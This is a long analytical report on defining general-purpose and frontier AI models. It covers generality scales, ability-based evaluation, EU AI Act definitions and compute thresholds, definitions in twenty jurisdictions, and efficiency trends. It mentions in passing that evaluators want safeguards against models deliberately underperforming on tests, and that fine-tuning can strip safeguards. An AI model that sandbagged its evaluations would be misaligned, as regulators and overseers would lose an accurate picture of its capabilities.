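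But matching the number to the list doesn't help if the list is uneven. If it had twenty entries for translation and one for programming, the five-language translator would outscore a model that writes software, answers legal questions and plans holidays. A translator for 100 languages would cover 9,900 translation directions. Someone has to decide, separately from the count, that translation and programming deserve similar weight.

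### Degrees of generality

Later researchers have mostly replaced the yes-or-no question with scales. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out the "Levels of AGI", a table from Google DeepMind with performance in the rows and breadth in the columns. Above a level for things that aren't AI, such as calculators, there are five levels of performance:

- Emerging systems are equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
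- Competent systems reach at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill.
- Expert systems reach the 90th percentile.
- Exceptional systems reach the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman systems outperform everyone.

Breadth has only two categories. Narrow systems do a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

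Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Breadth, the number of tasks a system does at that level or better, can only fall or stay the same as the level rises. In September 2023, for example, they classed ChatGPT as general at the emerging level but leading language models as narrow at the competent level, because the models were that good only at a subset of tasks, such as short essays and simple code. Breadth and level of performance are still separate properties, but measuring breadth requires choosing a level first.

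The table doesn't provide a test, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and set no figure, such as 90%, for the share a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They think no one could list everything a sufficiently general system could do, so they want a "living" benchmark that testers keep adding tasks to. A system would not count as general at a given level if testers found tasks that people can typically do and it can't. It would pass, for practical purposes, once its remaining failures were too odd to matter.

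A later review of AGI definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), credits the framework with making generality an explicit axis, but finds no settled procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Without one, much of the decision rests with the laboratory that wrote the framework.

Two columns are also too few for many purposes. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees, and they propose five above zero:

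| Degree | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks with a common structure and type of objective | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought | None |
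| G.5 | The whole range of human cognitive tasks | None |

This scale works well for the translator, which belongs at G.2 whether it does one task or twenty. It is harder to apply between G.2 and G.3, where general-purpose AI presumably begins. A self-driving car has to recognise objects, anticipate other drivers and plan a route. Those jobs arguably need different abilities, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the car at G.2 because they all belong to driving. We therefore have to decide when two domains are distinct, which raises the same problem as deciding when two tasks are. The scale is also coarse, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer and ChatGPT-3.5 could only chat, yet both are at G.3.

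### Measuring abilities instead of tasks

A more recent approach is to rate what each task demands rather than count tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 18 scales for what a problem can demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding what other people believe. A problem scores 0 on a scale if it doesn't need that ability, and 5 or above if it needs a great deal of it. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 problems from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five human raters.

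Running a model on these problems gives an ability score for each scale. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues keep only the problems where no other demand is higher than that one. They plot the model's success rate against the level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve, which in its standard form is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand of the problem, k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability, defined as the demand at which it succeeds half the time. The open model Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for natural science.

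This score has the advantage of not depending on how many problems of each kind the test contains. Llama answered 62% of the natural-science problems correctly. If the testers repeated the hardest ones 500 times, its average would drop below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. A developer therefore can't raise a system's scores by splitting one task into many versions. The five-language translator's twenty directions make much the same demands, so together they produce one modest profile, with some skill at understanding and expressing text and perhaps none in mathematics.

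A profile can also explain failures. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a problem with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the method after its publication in *Nature*, reports that it predicted whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed at new tasks with about 88% accuracy. Ability scales have an advantage over task lists because a poor set of scales would predict badly, while nobody can check whether 300 is the correct number of work activities.

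Someone still has to choose which abilities to measure. The first version covers only text, and most of its benchmarks include almost nothing on spatial or social reasoning, so it may overlook the areas where models are narrow. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes another taxonomy, arguing that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or reliably compare models with people.

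### A European attempt to turn profiles into a verdict

Burden and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the ability scales, tried to use the scales to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a model is general. Their study appeared in a collection that the Joint Research Centre (2025) published to inform work on the AI Act, though it gives the researchers' views rather than the Commission's. To reduce developers' work, they narrow 14 cognitive abilities to four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They first rule out any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. Each remaining model is then tested in all four domains, in whichever modality suits it best, and a formula combines the scores.

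Burden and colleagues would ideally tie the scores to people, so that level 3 means a problem one person in 1,000 can solve. That is hard at the top of the scale, because finding one person in 100,000 means testing about 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier problems. Their trial on 15 language models used the original scale. Six of the results show what happens as the threshold moves:

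| Model | Average ability | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | No | No | No |

Eight of the 15 models pass with a cut-off of 3.5, four with 4.0 and one with 4.5. Burden and colleagues don't recommend a cut-off, but they say 4.0 seems to match what people intuitively regard as general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example, although their table shows it would narrowly fail at that cut-off.

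A more basic problem with the 4.0 cutoff is that the average measures how hard a problem a model can solve, not how broad its abilities are. The cutoff excludes GPT-3.5 Turbo, which can translate, summarise, write code and give advice, and which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same degree of generality as the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Breadth would show in how evenly a model scores across domains, and this hardly differs between models. The harmonic mean, which drops sharply if a model is weak in one domain, is only about 3% below the ordinary average for both o1 and the tiny Llama-3.2-1B. The small model scores lower than o1 in every domain, but its scores are about as even.

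The study is right to include some minimum level of performance in a legal test, because the AI Act requires a general-purpose model to do a wide range of tasks "competently". But a minimum that GPT-3.5 Turbo can't reach is too high to measure generality. The method also underrates raw models, because it tests them as they are, even though developers could easily fine-tune them into capable assistants.

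Whether a system counts as general also depends on how many domains it must pass. A model that fails in one domain is excluded if it must pass them all, but included if three out of four are enough. The tools a model is given can change the result too, so Burden and colleagues want evaluators to decide which tools are allowed before testing. They also want safeguards against deliberate underperformance.

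### What "no hard line" means

None of these methods finds a point where narrow AI stops and general-purpose AI starts, but that doesn't mean there is no real difference between them.

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, uses the example of baldness. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly wasn't, but some people are in between, and our use of the word doesn't set an exact number of hairs as the cutoff. "General-purpose" is vague in two ways, because there is no exact number of tasks a system must perform to qualify and no exact unit for counting them.

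Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so repeating the step "proves" that a single grain is a heap. The same argument applies to the term "general-purpose". Suppose a model that can do 10,000 tasks is general-purpose. Losing one task doesn't seem enough to make it narrow, but repeating that step 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a program that does a single task is general-purpose too.

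The conclusion is absurd, so something in the argument is wrong. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists three popular theories about where the error lies. On the epistemic theory, there is an exact boundary, but we can't know where it is. On the degree theory, statements can be partly true, so "this model is general-purpose" becomes slightly less true with each lost task. On the supervaluationist theory, a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. We can classify AI systems without settling which theory is right, because on all three GPT-6 Astra is general-purpose, Stockfish is narrow, and the small-step argument fails.

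The supervaluationist idea also provides a practical test. If a system is classified the same way under every sensible list of tasks and threshold, the vagueness doesn't matter for that system. If the classification changes, the system is a borderline case, and more measurement may not resolve it. A program that translates, summarises and answers questions about documents but does nothing else might be such a case. A sensible list has to classify the clear cases correctly, so a list that makes a five-language translator general-purpose isn't sensible, and its result for the translator shouldn't count.

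People who make rules often can't leave borderline cases open, so they choose a cut-off. Many countries let people vote at 18. Judgement develops gradually, and 17 or 19 would probably work about as well, but elections need some age, and 18 separates most children from most adults in a way that officials can check. The purpose of a cut-off justifies it but also limits the choice, since a voting age of 6 or 60 would defeat that purpose.

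Similarly, no model in the European trial scored between 2.85 and 3.63, so any threshold in that gap would have sorted the 15 models the same way. But such a threshold classified GPT-3.5 Turbo as narrow, which raised a serious question about whether the threshold belonged in the gap at all. The gap also depended on which models the researchers happened to test, and new models could fill it.

A developer can choose to stay just below a threshold, whereas nobody can choose to stay below the voting age. If a system's classification has major consequences, the cut-off needs to be hard to game as well as roughly in the right place, and there should be some way to correct the result when it misclassifies a clear case. This helps explain the appeal of rules like the European Commission's, which combines training compute with the type of output, is easier to check than a count of tasks, and allows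 exceptions.

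## How do laws decide which models are general-purpose?

A law has to settle borderline cases that a report can leave open, because classifying a model as general-purpose creates legal duties. Under the EU AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must normally keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company that can't tell whether it has these duties may pay for needless paperwork or break the law by accident.

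Mistakes in classifying a model became more expensive on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of it. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria.

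### The EU's two definitions

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act doesn't specify how many tasks count as a wide range, and it isn't clear what "significant generality" adds to that requirement. The word "competently" excludes a program that attempts everything and does it all badly, but the Act doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

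The definition also mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. A language model, for example, predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the word that follows. Nobody has to label the data by hand, so developers can use enormous amounts of it. The definition introduces the phrase with "including where", so self-supervision is typical of these models but not required.

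A model counts as general-purpose "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so offering it through a paid online service instead of as a download doesn't change its status. It must also be possible to integrate the model into a variety of other products. This requirement rarely changes the result, since a model that can do many tasks will fit into many products. But it reflects one of the main reasons for regulating models, which is that other businesses build on them and need to know what they are getting.

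The last phrase exempts models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exemption does not depend on how general a model is. It also does not cover every unreleased model, because the Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service the company sells.

Under Article 3(66), a general-purpose AI system must run on a general-purpose model and must itself be able to serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. ChatGPT meets both conditions. A dental practice's booking page that runs on a leading model but can only take bookings meets only the first, though the model's developer still has its legal duties. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* instead counts any system built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose.

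The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change either definition. It changed the Act's list of definitions only by redefining "safety component" and adding two entries on company size.

### The 10²³ criterion

A developer who reads Article 3(63) still has to decide what counts as a wide range of distinct tasks, and counting tasks doesn't give a reliable answer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a shortcut. The Commission thought it wasn't feasible to list the tasks a model must be able to do, and it wanted a test that companies could check easily. Under its "indicative criterion", a model counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

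- Its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP.
- It can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

The number comes from one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. According to recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters that developers trained on "a large amount of data" should count as general. The recital doesn't specify how much data is large, but the usual formula for training compute shows what the Commission's threshold implies for a model with exactly a billion parameters:

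training tokens = 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

That is about 17 trillion tokens. A larger model needs less data to reach the threshold. A model with 31 billion parameters, the size of Gemma 4 31B, needs about 540 billion tokens.

Because the compute threshold combines size and data into one number, it sometimes contradicts the recital's minimum of a billion parameters. To support its threshold, the European Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. Another has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above it. The recital's minimum would rule out the second model but not the first.

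Developers may also estimate their compute with an error of up to 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10²² FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²³ and crossed the threshold.

The threshold was originally ten times lower. In April 2025 the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed 10²² FLOP, on the grounds that developers typically used about that much to train a model with a billion parameters. Three months later the Commission gave the typical amount as 10²³. It said the earlier sample had included models that academic groups and non-profits trained purely for research, which didn't represent the models the Act should cover. That is a fair reason, since the Act is mainly about products on the market, but it means the threshold reflects how companies trained small models in 2025 rather than a point at which models become general.

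The Commission also changed the list of outputs. The AI Office had proposed to count any model that generates text or images as general-purpose, and had given a model trained only on computer code as an example of one that might be too narrow. The final guidelines drop that example and treat code as a kind of text, so a coding model above the threshold is now general-purpose by default. The AI Office had also considered classifying models by test results but judged them too immature, though the Commission says it may use them in future.

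The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and experience require, but its official page still lists only the July 2025 version.

### Exceptions in both directions

The criterion is only a first sort. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks significant generality or can't competently do a wide range of tasks. A model that doesn't meet it is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has both qualities. The European Commission gives one example of a model that is covered and nine of models that aren't. These seven show how the test works:

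| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of internet text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Speech transcriber | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Program that sharpens images | 10²⁴ | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
| Song generator | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
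| Chess or video-game player | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Weather model | 10²⁴ | No | No |

Six of the Commission's nine excluded models meet the criterion. The three that aren't in the table turn text into speech, repair damaged images and generate sound effects. All six are excluded only because someone judges their tasks too narrow, and the criterion was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

That judgement is easy for a transcriber. It would be much harder for a model trained on legal texts that drafts contracts, summarises judgments and answers clients' questions, and the guidelines contain no example like it. They also give no example of a model that misses the criterion but is general anyway. The consultation paper had one, a speech model that matched general text models on benchmarks. (It would now meet the criterion directly, because speech counts as language.)

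The image sharpener doesn't seem to meet the final criterion, because it starts from an image rather than text. The same example appears in the consultation paper, which counted any image output, and the Commission probably kept the old reasoning by mistake. The program is excluded whether or not it meets the criterion.

Companies are likely to use the exception for narrow models above the threshold much more than the one for general models below it, because they have good reason to argue that a model is narrow. A developer has no reason to volunteer that a model below the threshold is general, so someone else has to notice. Businesses that build on the model can complain to the AI Office, and the office can ask for information, but both first have to suspect that the model is general.

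### When someone else modifies the model

Companies often adapt models that others have trained, and the Act doesn't specify when a company that does so takes on a developer's duties. The Commission has set another indicative criterion, under which a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

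Very few adaptations come close to the limit. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the limit is about 6 × 10²³ operations. A company that updated every parameter would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens to pass it. Fine-tuning the same model once on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, a ten-millionth of the original total. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

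The limit is relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute with a larger model. People who adapt large models would therefore reach a fixed limit sooner than people who make similar changes to small ones. If the person adapting a model doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original belongs to the Act's stricter class of models with "systemic risk".

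Companies that do pass the limit have lighter duties than the original developer. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission explains that they only have to document what they changed and the new data they used, not the whole model. (Adapters of systemic-risk models have further duties.)

The rule effectively spares small businesses, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Fine-tuning with little compute can remove a model's safeguards, which may matter more to the public than training it on trillions more tokens of Finnish text. The Commission's underlying principle is that someone who adapts a model should become a provider only if the change in its generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. The one-third threshold is a rough guide to whether a change is significant, and it will miss some important changes that take little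 compute.

The rule also doesn't determine whether the modified model is still general. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes a general-purpose model to find tumours will almost never become a model provider, and the original developer keeps its duties for the original model. Other parts of the Act may still apply to the supplier's finished product.

### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Most governments outside the EU have not tried to define generality in this much detail. Schwab and colleagues looked for definitions in the official texts of nineteen countries and the EU, including laws, guidance, strategies and bills. Five researchers searched each jurisdiction's texts using the same search terms between 8 June and 30 July 2026, and outside experts checked the results. A text counted as defining the class only if it explained a term such as "general-purpose AI", "foundation model" or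 "generative AI", rather than just using it.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition, all except Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. But only 42 of the 101 texts that the researchers considered relevant define the class of AI they are about. Definitions are rarest in binding laws and regulations, where they matter most. Of the 20 in this group, 15 impose duties without a definition.

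Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions and checked each for six features: large scale, a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and potential for high impact. Just over two thirds of the definitions don't mention a variety of tasks. The most common feature, training on unlabelled data, appears in only 22. Eighteen have none of the six features, because they define generative AI by what it produces.

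Those eighteen definitions partly explain the low figure for breadth, since generative AI can be narrow rather than general-purpose, as a song generator is. But even among the remaining 34, about half don't mention a variety of tasks.

The study also distinguishes five ways in which a definition can bring a system into scope:

- **Description:** the system matches a written description.
- **Capability:** it crosses a numerical threshold, such as an amount of training compute or a number of parameters. (The label is the researchers' own. Neither number measures capability directly.)
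- **Use:** someone deploys it in a particular way or setting.
- **Designation:** a public authority formally names it.
- **Output:** it produces a certain kind of content.

Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions rely on descriptions, outputs or both. The other two, the EU and South Korea, add a numerical threshold and a power to designate models, and South Korea also has a test based on use. Schwab and colleagues conclude that in these two places a threshold or a designation settles whether a provider's model counts as general-purpose, whereas providers elsewhere must judge whether a description fits.

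This overstates the difference for the EU. The Commission's power to designate models and the Act's own compute threshold only determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Whether a model is general-purpose depends on the description in Article 3(63), and the 10²³ criterion is non-binding guidance on how to read that description.

Korea's four definitions, including the binding ones in its 2025 Framework Act and 2026 Enforcement Decree, seem to be further from the idea of generality. Together they mention scale, training on unlabelled data, advanced performance and high impact, but not a variety of tasks. Korea therefore appears to select models by how large and consequential they are, and breadth matters only to the extent that it accompanies size. This reading is less secure than the others because nobody on the team read Korean well, so they relied on AI-assisted translation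 with checks by experts.

The study has other limits. Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, and they left out the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from. They also drew their six features partly from the EU AI Act, so it is unsurprising, as they acknowledge, that only the EU's definitions cover all six.

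### How well do compute and output type stand in for generality?

Compute has advantages as a legal test. Developers can estimate it before training, and they can't lower it by making a model perform badly on purpose. It is also somewhat related to breadth, since a model usually needs many parameters and a lot of data to become competent at many things.

Outsiders have a harder time checking whether a model exceeds the threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that when the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might have been. More than a third of the candidates were therefore uncertain, at least to people without the developers' figures.

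A more serious weakness is that compute measures the amount of calculation used in training, not the range of tasks a model can do. The same 10²⁴ operations can produce a chatbot or a transcriber. Compute can also be low for a model that learned from a stronger one. For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the computation that directly updates the model's own parameters. If a developer trains a model with a billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens written by a leading chatbot, the total is 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, because the computation used to train the chatbot doesn't count. The small model may still learn to do many of the chatbot's tasks.

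Both kinds of error will probably become more common if the threshold stays fixed. Broad models will increasingly fall below it as developers learn to get more from each operation, and cheaper computation will bring more of the narrow ones above it.

Considering output type as well as compute corrects some of these errors. The output test excludes the chess player and the weather model however much compute they used, and the compute test excludes tiny text generators. Language is also a good choice of output. The European Commission argues that models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality gives such a wide range of capabilities. The case for including image and video generators is weaker. The Commission concedes that their capabilities are typically narrower, but includes them because they can produce such varied pictures.

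Neither condition distinguishes a narrow model that produces language, such as the transcriber, from a general-purpose one. The list of outputs also leaves out models that are broad in other ways. A robot controller that could cook, clean and repair furniture would fail the criterion if it produced only movements, and some biological models raise the same problem. Such a model could still qualify under Article 3(63), but the Commission would have to assess its range of tasks directly.

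## Where does the frontier begin?

A model can lose its place at the frontier without changing. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 137 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. OpenAI's o1 scored 143 that December, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 145 the following March. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's o3 reached 147, ten points above o1-mini.

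Unlike breadth, frontier status depends on how a model compares with all its competitors, so a list of frontier models needs a date. It also needs to include models within some margin of the top score, because which model scores highest often depends on noise. For example, Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap, so o3's lead may not have been real.

The margin determines how long a model stays at the frontier. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the best score was rising by about 0.55 units a year. If "frontier" means within 0.2 units of the leader, a model that leads on its release day keeps its status for about:

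0.2 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.36 years

That is a little over four months. Halving the margin would halve the time, and nothing in the data favours one margin over another.

### Three ways to mark it

One way to mark the frontier is to compare a model with the current leaders. Another is to set a threshold for training compute, and a third is to set a minimum score on capability tests.

| Method | When developers know the result | Does the line move? | Typical mistake |
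|---|---|---|---|
| Match the most advanced models | After testing the model and its rivals | Yes, with each new leader | Drops a dangerous model once better ones appear |
| Exceed a compute threshold | Before or during training | Only if someone changes it | Misses efficient models and includes wasteful ones |
| Reach a level on capability tests | After testing | Only if someone changes it | Misses abilities that the testers failed to bring out |

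The EU AI Act uses both a comparison with other models and a compute threshold to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which face stricter rules. These are models with "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models. By the usual formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

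A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notice that the model doesn't match the leaders or doesn't present systemic risks for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that ignores them while it waits takes a risk. The duties include testing the model against deliberate attacks, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

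The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission must then show that the model belongs in the class, whereas the provider of a model above the threshold must show that the model doesn't belong.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold ten times higher. According to Schwab and colleagues, the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". The definition doesn't compare a model with its rivals. Schwab and colleagues used the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Outside estimates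 of compute put both Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below it.

### Leading models below the line

Anthropic has since published information that makes a threshold of 10²⁶ look too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. By operations alone, these models fall below California's threshold, as do those of Mistral and Cohere.

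The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's definition, but only because of those models.

Strong models can fit under the line because developers keep getting more out of each operation. Ho and colleagues estimate how quickly this happens, using the equation

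C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The number k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta had used the same recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year.

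If b rises and capability stays the same, the required compute must fall. Its natural logarithm falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77 a year, and e^1.77 is about 6. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today should therefore take the following amount after t years:

F = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

That gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The training compute needed for the capability would drop below the EU's threshold after roughly 15 months.

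The calculation assumes that the sixfold rate stays constant, and the rate itself is very uncertain. The three generations of Llama give central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50:

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
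| 50-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

At the fastest rate, the capability would be below even the threshold for general-purpose models after two years. At the slowest rate, the threshold would never go out of date for this reason.

Ho and colleagues also assume the same rate for small and large training runs, because they didn't have enough data to test this assumption, which may well be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. An experiment with very small models is at least consistent with that pattern. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training data and model recipes from different years from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations.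 They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. Multiplied, these gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

Patel and Han tested only the first stage of training, on fairly easy questions, so their result doesn't refute the sixfold estimate. But if efficiency gains really are smaller in smaller runs, the compute needed for a capability falls more slowly the lower it gets. The figure after two years would be higher than 2.8 × 10²⁴.

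### Should the threshold rise or fall?

The answer depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to pick out the leaders should rise or fall with the amount of compute they use. One meant to cover a particular dangerous ability should fall every year as that ability takes less compute to reach. For example, if training a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon takes 10²⁶ operations today, next year's threshold should be about 1.7 × 10²⁵, however much compute the leaders are using by then. A single threshold can't serve both purposes when the leaders' training runs are growing.

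An argument in Washington in late 2026 mixed the two. In October David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He was objecting to a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic according to him, that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOPs as frontier models. On 30 November he added that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations of the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

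The information from Anthropic that Kaplan published four days later weakens the comparison, because some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶ operations, so the gap for them is less than tenfold. Sacks is probably right that a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ will cover more and more companies as computation gets cheaper, many of them far behind the leaders. That is a serious objection if the bill is supposed to regulate only the leaders, but a much weaker one if it is supposed to cover dangerous abilities, since a model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous when other models are more advanced.

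### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of using compute is that it is only needed for choosing which models deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate it in advance, so they can warn a regulator before the model exists, which no capability test allows.

Good tests are also expensive. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one design in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Nobody could do this for every small model released, and for most of them it would be a waste of time.

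When a threshold serves as a filter, a false alarm usually does less harm than a miss. A low threshold that allows exemptions is therefore better than a high one that doesn't, which favours the EU's approach over California's. But false alarms are still a burden, because a European provider has the extra duties until the Commission accepts its arguments for an exemption. A small company might train a slightly smaller model to avoid those duties.

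The compute filter also needs a backup for the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a strong model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if it or the scientific panel notices the model. If the sixfold estimate is right, they will probably have to look for such models more often each year.

### Gains that a compute total misses

Ho and colleagues' calculation is about models that reach the same capability with less training. Other methods weaken the link between training compute and capability in different ways.

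Kaplan's data illustrate the effect of post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model tries to solve problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good answers. Loss measures the first stage, pretraining, and is lower when a model predicts text better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists losses alongside scores on Anthropic's own capability index. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

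The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is large. Epoch AI's index gives o1 almost the same score, 142.7, so the two scales seem similar. On Epoch AI's scale, the frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Post-training and reasoning may therefore have added about as much as a year of progress at the frontier, with almost no change in how well the underlying model predicted text.

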